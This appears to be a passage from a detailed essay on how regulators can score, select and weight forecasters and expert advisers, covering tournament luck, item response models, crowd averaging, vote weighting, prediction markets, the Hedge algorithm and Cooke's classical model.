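MacKay's mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments on football. He won the 2010 World Cup tournament, over 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002. The runner-up, his head of department, had been copying the bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that he was probably lucky, and that most of the leading players' ranks could be trusted only to within three to five places. An agency with records of that length would do better to sort people into a few broad bands than to rank them.

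A better question format can make up for a shorter record. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asked 1,147 people about quantities such as the dollar's value in roubles on a certain date. In the probability format, people spread probabilities over five ranges of values. In the quantile format, they gave the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. Sets of only six questions had reliabilities between 0.54 and 0.76 in the quantile format, but between 0.06 and 0.56 in the probability format.

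A typical quantile set had a reliability of about 0.66. Matching that would take about 95 questions with a reliability of 0.02 each. Part of the advantage comes from the scoring, because a quantile score depends on how far each value was from the outcome and so distinguishes a near miss from a large one. Under the probability format, when the outcome was a surprise, only poor forecasters who had bet heavily on an unlikely range could get a perfect score. The quantile format confused some people, who entered their five values in the wrong order. It also works only for quantities. A regulator could use it to ask how many laboratory infections there will be next year, but not whether a particular reactor will melt down.

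### Correcting for difficulty and timing

The model of skill plus error assumes that everyone faced equally hard questions. This is rarely true in open tournaments, where people choose which questions to answer and when. The standardised scores that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe remove differences in average difficulty. But some questions are also better measures of skill than others, and any question gets easier as its closing date approaches.

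Item response models, which come from educational testing, can deal with both problems. They estimate people's ability and the properties of the questions at the same time. In a common version, the probability that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a person whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of getting it right. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates people just above that level from people just below. If a is 2, someone one unit above b has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and someone one unit below has a 12% chance. If a is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of ability.

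Forecasts aren't simply right or wrong, so Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model linking proper scoring rules to item response theory*, linked these models to proper scoring rules. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu used a version that predicts a rescaled Brier score and includes the time t left until the question closes:

expected accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ

An average forecaster's accuracy is b₁ when a question closes and falls towards b₀ for earlier forecasts, at a speed set by b₂. The last term adds the forecaster's ability, θ, multiplied by the question's sensitivity to ability, λ. Someone who was right months before closing therefore gets more credit than someone who was equally right the day before.

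They tested the model on IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition of 2018 and 2019, which assigned forecasters to research teams at random. In the first season, they used the volunteers' results on the first 80 questions that closed to predict their accuracy on the other 108. The item response scores, together with test results and personal details, explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Scores from a simpler statistical model, which also corrected for difficulty and timing, explained 41%, and plain standardised scores explained 34%.

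The item response model had a smaller advantage on a stricter test, in which the researchers fitted their predictions on one set of questions and checked them on another. When predictions used only past accuracy and activity, those from the item response model correlated at 0.41 with later accuracy, compared with 0.36 for the simpler model and 0.28 for standardised scores. In the second season the two models tied at 0.55, with standardised scores at 0.48. The simpler model runs in seconds, while the item response model can take an hour or more. Most agencies would lose little by choosing the simpler model, but they should correct for timing somehow.

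### When a record overtakes a test

Intelligence tests are one way to assess a new forecaster who has no record. Volunteers in the first season spent about 50 minutes on numerical reasoning problems, puzzles, a political quiz and questions about their thinking style. These tests were the most useful information available at the start, but Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found that once 20 questions had closed, past performance predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. The same was true in the second season, when the forecasters were 547 paid online workers.

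The twenty-question mark is less significant than it appears. It counts the questions that had closed for the whole group, and by then the volunteers had made an average of 36 forecasts each, including updates. "Past performance" also included how active people had been. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts someone had made was a better predictor than their accuracy until about 40 questions had closed. Paid workers all put in similar effort, and for them accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

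A short record can predict later accuracy better than the tests, mainly because the tests are weak predictors. On their own, they had a correlation with later accuracy of only 0.30 in the first season and 0.21 in the second. An agency with 20 resolved questions should prefer the record to an intelligence test, but 20 questions are too few to identify the best person with any confidence.

Results from the two seasons also support using longer records. The volunteers answered an average of 14 questions each, and the correlation between their scores in the two halves of the season was 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the scoring method. The paid workers answered 55, and the correlation for them was 0.54 to 0.66.

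### Why the winner is often not the best

The more contestants a tournament has, the more likely it is that someone wins by luck. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions about events whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The best contestant always knew the true probability and the worst was always 30 percentage points off, with the others spread evenly between them. On each question, a contestant's forecast was equally likely to be too high or too low.

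In a contest between two people, the more skilled one usually won. For example, someone who was 10 points off beat someone who was 15 points off 78% of the time. In the full tournament, however, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300 forecasters, and the very best never won.

The best contestants gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. The weaker ones scattered their forecasts around the true probabilities, and there were so many of them that someone's errors happened to be in the direction of the actual outcomes. In Aldous's example, every event has a true probability of 50%, and a perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random has a worse expected score of 29, but with a standard deviation of 1.83. In a field of 300, a few people will be lucky enough to score about three standard deviations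 better than expected, so the winning score will be around 23, and the winner may well be a quite poor forecaster.

The result depends on some forecasters being nearly perfect. When Aldous gave even the best contestant an error of 15 percentage points, the better forecasters became more likely to win, though by less than most people would guess. Few people are nearly perfect on hard questions about technology, so the effect is probably weaker on those questions than in his first simulation. He also assumed that forecasters' errors were independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

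Aldous thinks his result casts some doubt on the Good Judgment Project's practice of selecting each year's top performers. The project's best defence is that it scored them again on the next year's questions. Any agency can take the same precaution by choosing more people than it needs and cutting the group after a second round of scoring. It should be more wary of giving a single prize or post to whoever finishes first. Doing so also tempts people to misreport what they believe.

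### People who called one extreme event

Advisers on risk often become famous for one spectacular warning. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event can indicate poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model and found consistent results in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economic forecasters.

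Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a few signals predict them often. Suppose 90 of 100 analysts are careful and 10 are excitable, and that 2% of the careful ones and 30% of the excitable ones predict a crash that then happens. About two careful analysts and three excitable ones would be right, so most of the correct predictions would come from a tenth of the pool. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports Fang's worry that forecaster-of-the-year awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

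One analyst in the *Journal*'s surveys made six correct extreme forecasts, more than anyone else, but had the worst record overall. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that this analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian maker of $250 jeans that couldn't keep up with demand. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

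One analyst and one anecdote would be thin evidence without the model and the experiments. The surveys also covered only interest rates and inflation, over three years according to Warwick Business School. Regulators also care about more than average accuracy. If missing a disaster does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, an adviser who raises ten false alarms for every real one could be well worth having. But the regulator has to know about the false alarms, because if it looks only at who foresaw the last catastrophe, advisers can most reliably impress it by predicting one every year.

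### The limit for rare disasters

Scoring every forecast still doesn't help much when the event almost never happens. Suppose one adviser says that a certain kind of accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, and another says 0.1%. After a year without an accident, the evidence favours the second adviser by a factor of

0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009

That is almost nothing. These factors multiply, so the number of quiet years needed to favour the second adviser by 10 to 1 is

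ln 10 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 254

The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant for 254 years, but no technology's risk stays constant for that long. Even if it did, and the first adviser were right, there would be about an 8% chance of having no accident in that time.

But a single accident would favour the first adviser by 0.01 / 0.001, or 10 to 1, cancelling out the evidence from all 254 years. Until an accident happens, the adviser who gives the lower number gets the better score every year, whether or not the number is right.

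A different scoring rule can penalise false reassurance more heavily, but it can't produce more evidence. The Brier score hardly distinguishes the two advisers even if there is an accident, when they would score 0.98 and 0.998. MacKay describes a proper scoring rule for events such as earthquakes, under which higher scores are better. A forecaster who gives the event a probability of q receives 1 − q every year, plus the natural logarithm of q (a negative number) if the event happens. The two advisers would get 0.99 and 0.999 in a quiet year, but −3.6 and −5.9 in a year with an accident. An agency using this rule might still wait centuries to learn which adviser to trust.

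With 100 similar plants whose risks are independent, it would take only about two and a half years to accumulate 254 plant-years of records. A regulator of chemical works may have that many plants to observe. Someone estimating the chance of a first engineered pandemic has no past cases, and will have to judge advisers on something other than their record on such events.

### The one-hour test

Several researchers have looked for ways to identify good forecasters without waiting for a long record. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 measures and ranked them roughly by how closely they relate to skill. Past accuracy came first, followed by closeness to other people's forecasts, behaviour such as frequent updating, psychological tests, and expertise, including the kind listed on a résumé.

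The most ambitious shortcut is a test that takes about an hour. Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. The tests in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition were far less predictive.

The 75% figure describes how well the test predicts the accuracy of other short-range numerical forecasts by the same online participants. For *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues surveyed people in seven waves. Their preregistered plan was to use answers from the second, fourth and sixth waves to predict the accuracy of forecasts in the first and seventh, about a month apart. The forecasts were about quantities such as food price inflation, and the accuracy score depended on the distance between people's quantiles and the outcome. The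 result doesn't show that the test can find people who are good at judging whether a new technology will cause a disaster.

The test also includes real forecasting questions, which may account for much of its predictive power. In the companion study by Zhu and colleagues, quantile forecasts from three surveys explained 66% of the variance in later quantile forecasts, without using cognitive tests. The one-hour test is therefore partly a short, very efficient track record, but nobody can score its forecasting questions until their outcomes are known.

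The rest of the test consists of problems that an agency can mark at once. In some, people revise a probability in light of new evidence. Others check whether people take into account how common something is. These skills predicted accuracy even after the researchers allowed for general intelligence. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, found a way to shorten this part by using an item response model to choose each person's next test based on their results so far, as some university entrance exams do. Strong candidates then don't waste time on tests that only identify weak ones.

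People who scored in the top 20% on the one-hour test forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. But a third of the superforecasters who took it did not score above the 75th percentile, so an agency that admitted only the top quarter would turn them away. The test looks better suited to reducing a thousand applicants to two or three hundred, whom the agency could then score on real questions.

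### Scoring people against each other

When a question won't have an answer for decades, an agency can use intersubjective scoring, which scores forecasts by how close they are to everyone else's. One version treats the crowd's forecast as the true probability and calculates each person's expected Brier score.

Himmelstein (2021) explained it in a talk with a question about when he would finish his dissertation. He gave himself a 15% chance of finishing before the end of 2022. On the doubled scale, his Brier score would be 1.445 if he did and 0.045 if he didn't. An imagined crowd of experts put the chance at 25%, so his expected score was

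0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395

He would have had the best possible score, 0.375, by agreeing with the crowd exactly.

Scoring forecasters by how close they are to the average forecast identifies skilled people, even though it may seem to reward conformity. The average of many forecasts is usually fairly accurate because individual errors cancel out, so people who are consistently close to it tend to be accurate too. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) tested this in an experiment in which everyone forecast the same events at the same times, so nobody could gain from choosing easy questions or waiting for news. The scores were reliable and predicted accuracy before any outcome was known. Small groups chosen by these scores, and even single forecasters, came close to the accuracy of much larger crowds.

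The method fails when the crowd is wrong. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 30%, the crowd says 5%, and one engineer who has noticed a design fault says 30%. On the simple scale, where lower scores are better, she and a colleague who agrees with the crowd would score as follows.

| | Score against the crowd | Expected score against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, 30% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
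| Colleague, 5% | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The engineer is the better forecaster, but intersubjective scoring ranks her lower. The outcome of an ordinary question would help correct this within months, but if the question is about a disaster that may never happen, nothing would correct it, and the agency might drop the only adviser who had seen the problem. Goldman's warning about counting experts who don't judge independently applies here too. An agency could reasonably use closeness to the crowd to choose among unknown applicants. When someone with a good record on resolved questions disagrees with the crowd, however, the agency should ask for their reasons before marking them down.

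## Choosing a few, weighting everyone or averaging everyone

An agency that has scored fifty advisers and trusts the scores could listen only to the best adviser, average the estimates of the best few, weight everyone by their record (performance weighting), or ignore the records and weight everyone equally (equal weighting). Following only the best adviser is often a mistake, because an average of several advisers' estimates can be more accurate than any one of them.

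### When errors cancel out

How much averaging helps depends on how similar people's errors are. Suppose n people make forecasts that are neither too high nor too low on average. Their errors have a variance of v, and any two people's errors have a correlation of c. The expected squared error of their average is

v(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the n errors. That square is made up of the squares of the n individual errors, which average v, and n(n − 1) products of two people's errors, which average cv. Averaging divides the sum by n, and so its square by n², which gives the formula. If c is 0, the expected squared error shrinks to v/n. If c is 1, everyone makes the same error and the average is no better than one person's estimate. In between, the expected squared error can't fall below cv, however many people join.

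The table applies the formula to the agency's fifty advisers.

| Forecast used | v | c | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifty | 1 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Best adviser alone | 0.5 | – | 0.50 |
| Average of the best five | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Average of the best five, if they think alike | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 |

The best adviser has half the squared error of a typical one, but still does worse than the average of the full panel. The best five beat the full panel only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.40. The correlation could easily be higher, since the top-ranked advisers may have used the same method.

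Economists' errors are more similar than the ones in this example. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, drew thousands of random groups from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which goes back to 1968. As the groups grew, the squared error of their average forecast levelled off at about 80% of a single economist's for growth and 60% for inflation, which implies correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.6. Most of the improvement came from the first five people. At a correlation of 0.8, the formula implies that the average of five economists has 84% of one economist's squared error, and the average of twenty has 81%. An agency that consults five people rather than twenty therefore loses very little accuracy, and it can more than recover the loss if the five are better than average.

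The formula also assumes that people's errors have no common direction. In the same survey they do, according to *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), an analysis of more than ten thousand forecasting contests. If everyone is too low by the same amount b, every average has an extra squared error of b², and adding people does nothing to reduce it. A panel of fifty engineers who all overlook the same way for a valve to fail is no safer than a panel of five. (AI forecasters have a similar problem, since *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) notes that models from different companies tend to make the same errors.)

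### Small groups with good records

In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) compared the agency's options on 40 sets of laboratory estimates of things like temperatures and prices, and on about 28,000 professional forecasts of six US economic indicators. Before each question, they ranked people by their accuracy on either the previous question alone or all the earlier ones. They then checked how the top-ranked person, the top two to ten, and the whole panel did on the new question. The table gives each option's error as a fraction of the average person's error.

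| | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, averaged | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best person on the previous question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best person on all earlier questions | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small group, ranked on the previous question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small group, ranked on all earlier questions | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Relying on one person was the worst choice throughout. Averaged over all the sizes tested, small groups were significantly better than the full panel in only one of the four comparisons and about as good in the other three. Some sizes did better than this average. On the economic forecasts, three people were enough to beat the panel when the ranking used only the previous survey, and six were enough when it used the whole record.

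The published version of this research, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), covers 90 data sets and recommends groups of five. Soll gives a larger number in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. When he and his colleagues ranked economists by their performance over the previous five quarters, the best ten beat the whole crowd, and accuracy fell as they added more economists. The exact size of the group probably matters less than choosing more than one person.

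When left to choose for themselves, people tend to rely on a single expert. In another experiment, Mannes and colleagues asked 80 students to predict US interest rates 24 times using forecasts from eleven economists whose past errors they could see. Students who had to choose between one economist and the average of all eleven chose one economist 80% of the time. Other students, who could pick any subset, mostly chose small groups, most often just two economists. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always averaging all eleven.

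One reason is that many people misunderstand averaging. The same researchers described five forecasters whose typical errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and asked 96 adults how large the error of the five's average forecast would be. Sixty-seven of them said 30, which would be true only if all the errors were in the same direction. An official who makes this mistake will expect averaging to produce mediocre forecasts. But choosing one successful forecaster instead is risky. Sung Won Sohn, who made the famous inflation forecast after visiting a jeans maker, ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation in a panel of about fifty over the next six months.

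The Good Judgment Project's final season provides stronger evidence for choosing a few people. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared superforecasters with ordinary crowds about three times as large, on 136 questions. These are their scores on the doubled Brier scale, where lower is better.

| | 139 superforecasters in teams | 430 ordinary forecasters in teams |
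|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.166 | 0.228 |
| Weighted and extremized | 0.156 | 0.203 |

In the ordinary teams, the weighting formula gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times as much weight as the median one. Even with all this help, the ordinary crowd did worse than a plain average of the superforecasters. Two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 members between them, still scored about 0.176. In this tournament, then, the choice of forecasters mattered more than the method of combining their answers.

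An agency should expect a smaller benefit, because the project had found these people among thousands over three seasons. They also had practice and elite teammates, while 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that season.

### How much each vote should count

Some panels vote instead of giving probabilities, for example on whether a reactor design is safe enough to license. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush worked out how much each vote should count. If a member is right with probability p, her vote should have a weight of

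log(p / (1 − p))

and the panel should choose the side with the greater total weight. Shapley and Grofman published the same rule in 1984.

The rule follows from how evidence combines. Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" start out equally likely. A vote of "safe" from someone who is right 90% of the time makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of safety. A vote of "unsafe" from someone who is right 60% of the time divides those odds by 1.5. Five such votes divide them by 7.6, which leaves "safe" more likely, but six divide them by 11.4, which makes "unsafe" more likely. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the 90% voter has a weight of 2.20 and each 60% voter has a weight of 0.41.

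*Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* sets out when the best rule is a simple majority vote of everyone, and when it is a simple majority vote of only the most competent members. If three people are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, the two weaker members together outweigh the strongest, so the weighted rule gives the same result as a majority vote. The panel is right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for its best member. If the three are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the best member outweighs the other two and should decide alone, because a majority vote would be right only 79% of the time.

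The formula depends on several assumptions that a panel on technology risk will rarely meet:

- Members make their mistakes independently. If six people have all relied on the same safety report, their votes may be worth little more than one.
- The two answers are equally likely beforehand, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If licensing an unsafe reactor is a hundred times worse than rejecting a safe one, the panel should license only when the odds of safety are better than 100 to 1. Two members who are right 90% of the time and agree that it is safe only bring the odds to 81 to 1.
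- The panel knows how accurate each member is. Suppose someone has been right in nine of ten past votes, partly by luck, and her real accuracy is 75%. Her weight should be 1.10 rather than 2.20, and three colleagues who are right 60% of the time should be able to outvote her.

A panel can account for the harm each kind of mistake does by adding a fixed amount to one side, and for luck by shrinking each member's record towards the average. Correcting for shared mistakes is much harder, because the panel would have to know how often each pair of members are wrong at the same time.

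Larger panels do not always vote more accurately either. *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* notes that groups making policy decisions rarely have more than 40 members, and uses simulations and mathematical analysis to show that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate. The majority of a large group is almost certain to be right on easy questions and wrong on questions that mislead most people. Suppose members are right 70% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on misleading ones, and the two kinds are equally common. One person is then right 55% of the time and a majority of 11 people 58%, but a majority of 41 people only 55%.

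### Weighting people by what they add

Someone with an ordinary score can be very useful to a group if she is right when the others are wrong. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure this directly. To find a person's contribution, they score the group's average forecast with her in it, score it again without her, and average the difference over all the questions she answered:

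contribution = average of (group's score with her − group's score without her)

Their scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Suppose three people give an event a 20% chance, a fourth gives it 60%, and it happens. The group's average is 30%, which scores 51. Without the fourth person, the average would be 20%, which scores 36, so her contribution is +15. Each of the others contributes about −5. If all four had said 90%, each would have had an excellent individual score but a contribution of zero.

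Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose average contribution is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions. Unlike Cooke's method, this needs no separate test questions. They tested this on 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten of 104 current events. To predict each event, the researchers used weights calculated from the other 103.

| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
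| Weighting by contribution | 88.3 |
| Positive contributors only, equal weights | 86.5 |
| Everyone, equal weights | 83.7 |
| Everyone, weighted by their own past scores | 77.4 |

Excluding some people produced more than half of the improvement over equal weighting. On 90 later events, with the weights updated after each one, contribution weighting scored 87.9 and equal weighting scored 83.6. Contribution weighting did better on 71 of the events but worse on the economic ones.

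Weighting people by their own scores did worse than weighting them equally, which is surprising because the Good Judgment Project's winning formula included similar weights. The volunteers chose their own questions and had answered only 23 on average, so a high score may often have come from luck or easy questions. Contributions partly correct for difficulty because they compare each person with the group on the same question.

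Budescu and Chen also tested their method on 52 quarters of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. On inflation, contribution weighting scored 61.0, compared with 57.9 for equal weighting. A plain average of the top six contributors did best, at 62.6, but groups of fewer than three did worse than the whole panel. On economic growth, the panel knew too little for weighting to help much, and both the weighted and unweighted forecasts did worse than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

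These economists' skill was also often limited to one subject. Only 27% made positive contributions on both inflation and growth, while 41% did so on just one. An agency that uses contribution weights should probably calculate them separately for each subject, which means asking even more questions.

Contribution scores treat dissent very differently from intersubjective scores. The engineer who alone had noticed a design fault would get a large positive score if the accident happened and a negative one if it didn't, so the agency can't score her until it knows the outcome.

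### Markets as weighting devices

Prediction markets weight people without anyone calculating the weights. Traders who have been right have more money to bet, so they can move the price further the next time. In a simple theoretical market, Ann and Bob each have $100 and always bet to maximize the long-run growth of their money. Ann gives an event an 80% chance and Bob gives it 40%. The price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by their money, which is 60%. If the event happens, Ann ends up with $133 and Bob with $67, so her opinion counts twice as much as his in the next market.

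Real traders bet less systematically, and a market gives more influence to people who are confident or reckless. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and his co-authors randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in markets or to state probabilities in prediction polls. Over 261 events in two seasons, the market price was more accurate than a plain average of the polls. But team polls did better than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the combined probability. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions, when a regulator is most likely to need a forecast. This comparison excluded the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

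The polls may have won partly because the market had a poor design. Its traders could only deal with one another, so little happened when few were interested in a question. The later study by Atanasov and colleagues used markets with an automated dealer that always quoted a price. If the dealer has sold y shares in "yes" and z shares in "no", its price for "yes", in dollars, is

100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(z/b))

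where b controls how much each purchase moves the price. The project set b at 250, so buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market raised the price from $50 to about $60. In a randomised comparison over 147 questions, these markets scored 0.211 against 0.245 for the older kind. In the final season, they were statistically tied with the best polls, whether the traders were superforecasters or not.

A trader's wealth is nevertheless a noisy measure of skill, because one large bet can determine the result for a whole season. Among ordinary participants, the correlation between one season's ranking and the next was 0.20 in the markets and 0.38 in the polls. (People who reached the top 2% in a market did just as well afterwards as those who reached it in a poll, so markets can still identify the very best forecasters.) An agency that wants to learn whom to trust should therefore ask for probabilities,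 even if it also runs a market. Asking can also improve the forecasts, since *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with people's stated beliefs gave significantly more accurate forecasts than prices alone.

### Reweighting advisers after each outcome

An agency can also adjust advisers' weights itself by following a fixed rule. The best-known rule is the Hedge algorithm, which the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s. It works as follows:

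1. Give all N advisers the same weight.
2. Use the weighted average of their forecasts.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is a penalty between 0 and 1, such as the simple Brier score.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and go on to the next question.

η controls how quickly the weights change. For N advisers and T questions, a good choice is √(8 ln N / T), which is about 0.56 for 50 advisers and 100 questions. If one adviser gave a 70% probability to an event that happened and another gave it 30%, their losses are 0.09 and 0.49. With η at 0.56, the rule multiplies their weights by 0.95 and 0.76, so the first adviser's weight rises by about 25% relative to the second's.

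With this η, the agency's total loss exceeds that of the adviser who turns out to be best by at most

√((T/2) · ln N)

The guarantee doesn't depend on advisers being independent, their skill staying constant or the future resembling the past. It holds even if an enemy chooses the outcomes. If an agency asks enough questions, following the rule will therefore never leave it much worse off than following the best adviser from the start.

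This guarantee is useful only after a very large number of questions. With 50 advisers, the limit is about 0.14 per question after 100 questions and 0.014 after 10,000, but few agencies will ever resolve 10,000 questions about technology risk. A difference of 0.14 is large, since someone who says 50% to everything has a Brier score of only 0.25. Hedge usually does much better than this worst case, and related algorithms designed for squared errors have tighter guarantees.

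The guarantee is also relative to the best single adviser, which is often too low a standard. In the example of fifty advisers, the best one's squared error was 0.50 and the plain average's was 0.31. The agency can fix this by adding the plain average as a fifty-first adviser. The guarantee then covers the average too, and the limit hardly changes.

Hedge does not solve the problem of rare disasters either. In a year without a disaster, an adviser who gave it a 1% chance has almost the same loss as one who gave it a 0.1% chance, so their relative weights barely change.

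### Can diversity beat ability?

Some researchers have argued that choosing the best performers can make a group worse. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled agents searching for the best of many possible solutions, and found that a team chosen at random outperformed a team of the best individuals. In one version of the model, the solutions are points on a circle with random values, and each agent can look ahead only by a few fixed step lengths. An agent moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its steps leads to one. The next team member then continues from there.

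The top agents tend to have similar step lengths, so they get stuck in the same places. Page explained in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004) that the best problem solvers may not be very effective as a group if they think about a problem similarly.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls Hong and Page's argument "fundamentally flawed" and an example of the misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. Their theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, but that wherever the search gets stuck, someone in the population can improve on the result. It also assumes a pool of candidates so large that the top performers are practically identical. Those top performers can't help one another, but a large enough random team will almost always include someone who can, so the assumptions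 already contain most of the conclusion. Thompson also argues that random selection, rather than diversity, explains why the random teams do well in the simulations.

Defenders of the result reply that random teams succeed because their members search differently, and that random selection is only a way of getting such a team. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when it does. This seems right, and it leaves little reason to prefer a random panel to one whose members have good track records.

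The dispute also concerns a different task from forecasting. In Hong and Page's model, a team keeps the best solution that any member finds, so a weak member does no harm. In an average, everyone's errors count, and the formula for squared error shows how much accuracy is worth giving up for independence. If the errors of the agency's best five advisers have a correlation of 0.6 (c = 0.6), it would do better with five less accurate advisers (v = 0.8) whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, because the squared error of their average would be 0.35 instead of 0.41. An agency that wants to know how likely a laboratory leak is can measure both accuracy and correlation. If it wants a list of the ways a leak could happen, its task is closer to Hong and Page's, and it could sensibly include people with poor forecasting scores who consider possibilities the others don't.

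## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Few agencies can wait years for their advisers to build up a forecasting record. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to get a short record in a day or two. In his method, called the classical model, experts answer seed questions as well as the questions the agency needs answered. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. Experts who do better on the seed questions get more weight on the real ones.

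Nuclear regulators in Europe and the United States used the model in the 1990s. The World Health Organization has used it to estimate how much disease contaminated food causes, and scientists on Montserrat relied on it during a volcanic eruption that lasted more than twenty years. All of them had to quantify hazards with little data, as regulators of a new technology do.

### How the model scores an expert

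A seed question should come from the experts' own field and make them estimate rather than remember. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel on food-borne disease at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its 48 experts had to say how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

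Experts answer each question with three quantiles, the values that they think the true number has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of not exceeding. These divide the scale into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how the model turns these answers into a weight for each expert.

The first step is a calibration score. If an expert's probabilities are accurate and she answers ten seed questions, then on average 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 of the true values should fall in the four intervals. Suppose that 2, 3, 3 and 2 do. The model measures the mismatch with the formula

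2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have. The sum runs over the four intervals, so for this expert it is

20 × (0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05)) ≈ 6.2

Her calibration score is a p-value, the probability that someone with accurate probabilities would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. Over many questions, such a person's mismatch follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives this expert a score of about 0.10. Higher scores are better, and researchers usually call an expert statistically accurate if her score is at least 0.05.

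This expert therefore passes, even though four of the ten true values fell outside her 90% ranges. If her ranges were accurate, four or more would fall outside only about 1.3% of the time. The score is more lenient because it also depends on whether the true values split evenly above and below her middle estimates, and they did. Hanea and Nane add that the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions, so small differences between scores mean little.

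The score can also be too harsh. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) point out in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that an expert whose middle estimate was exactly right on nine questions out of ten could fail. The model counts an exact hit as falling in the second interval, so that interval would hold far too many true values.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. It compares her answers with an even spread over a range that covers all the experts' values, plus a margin. If r is the fraction of that range that lies in each of her intervals, her score for one question is

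Σ p ln(p / r)

On a scale from 0 to 100%, an expert whose three values are 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2, and one whose values are 30, 50 and 70 scores about 0.55. An expert who spreads her probability evenly scores zero. Her overall information score is the average over the questions.

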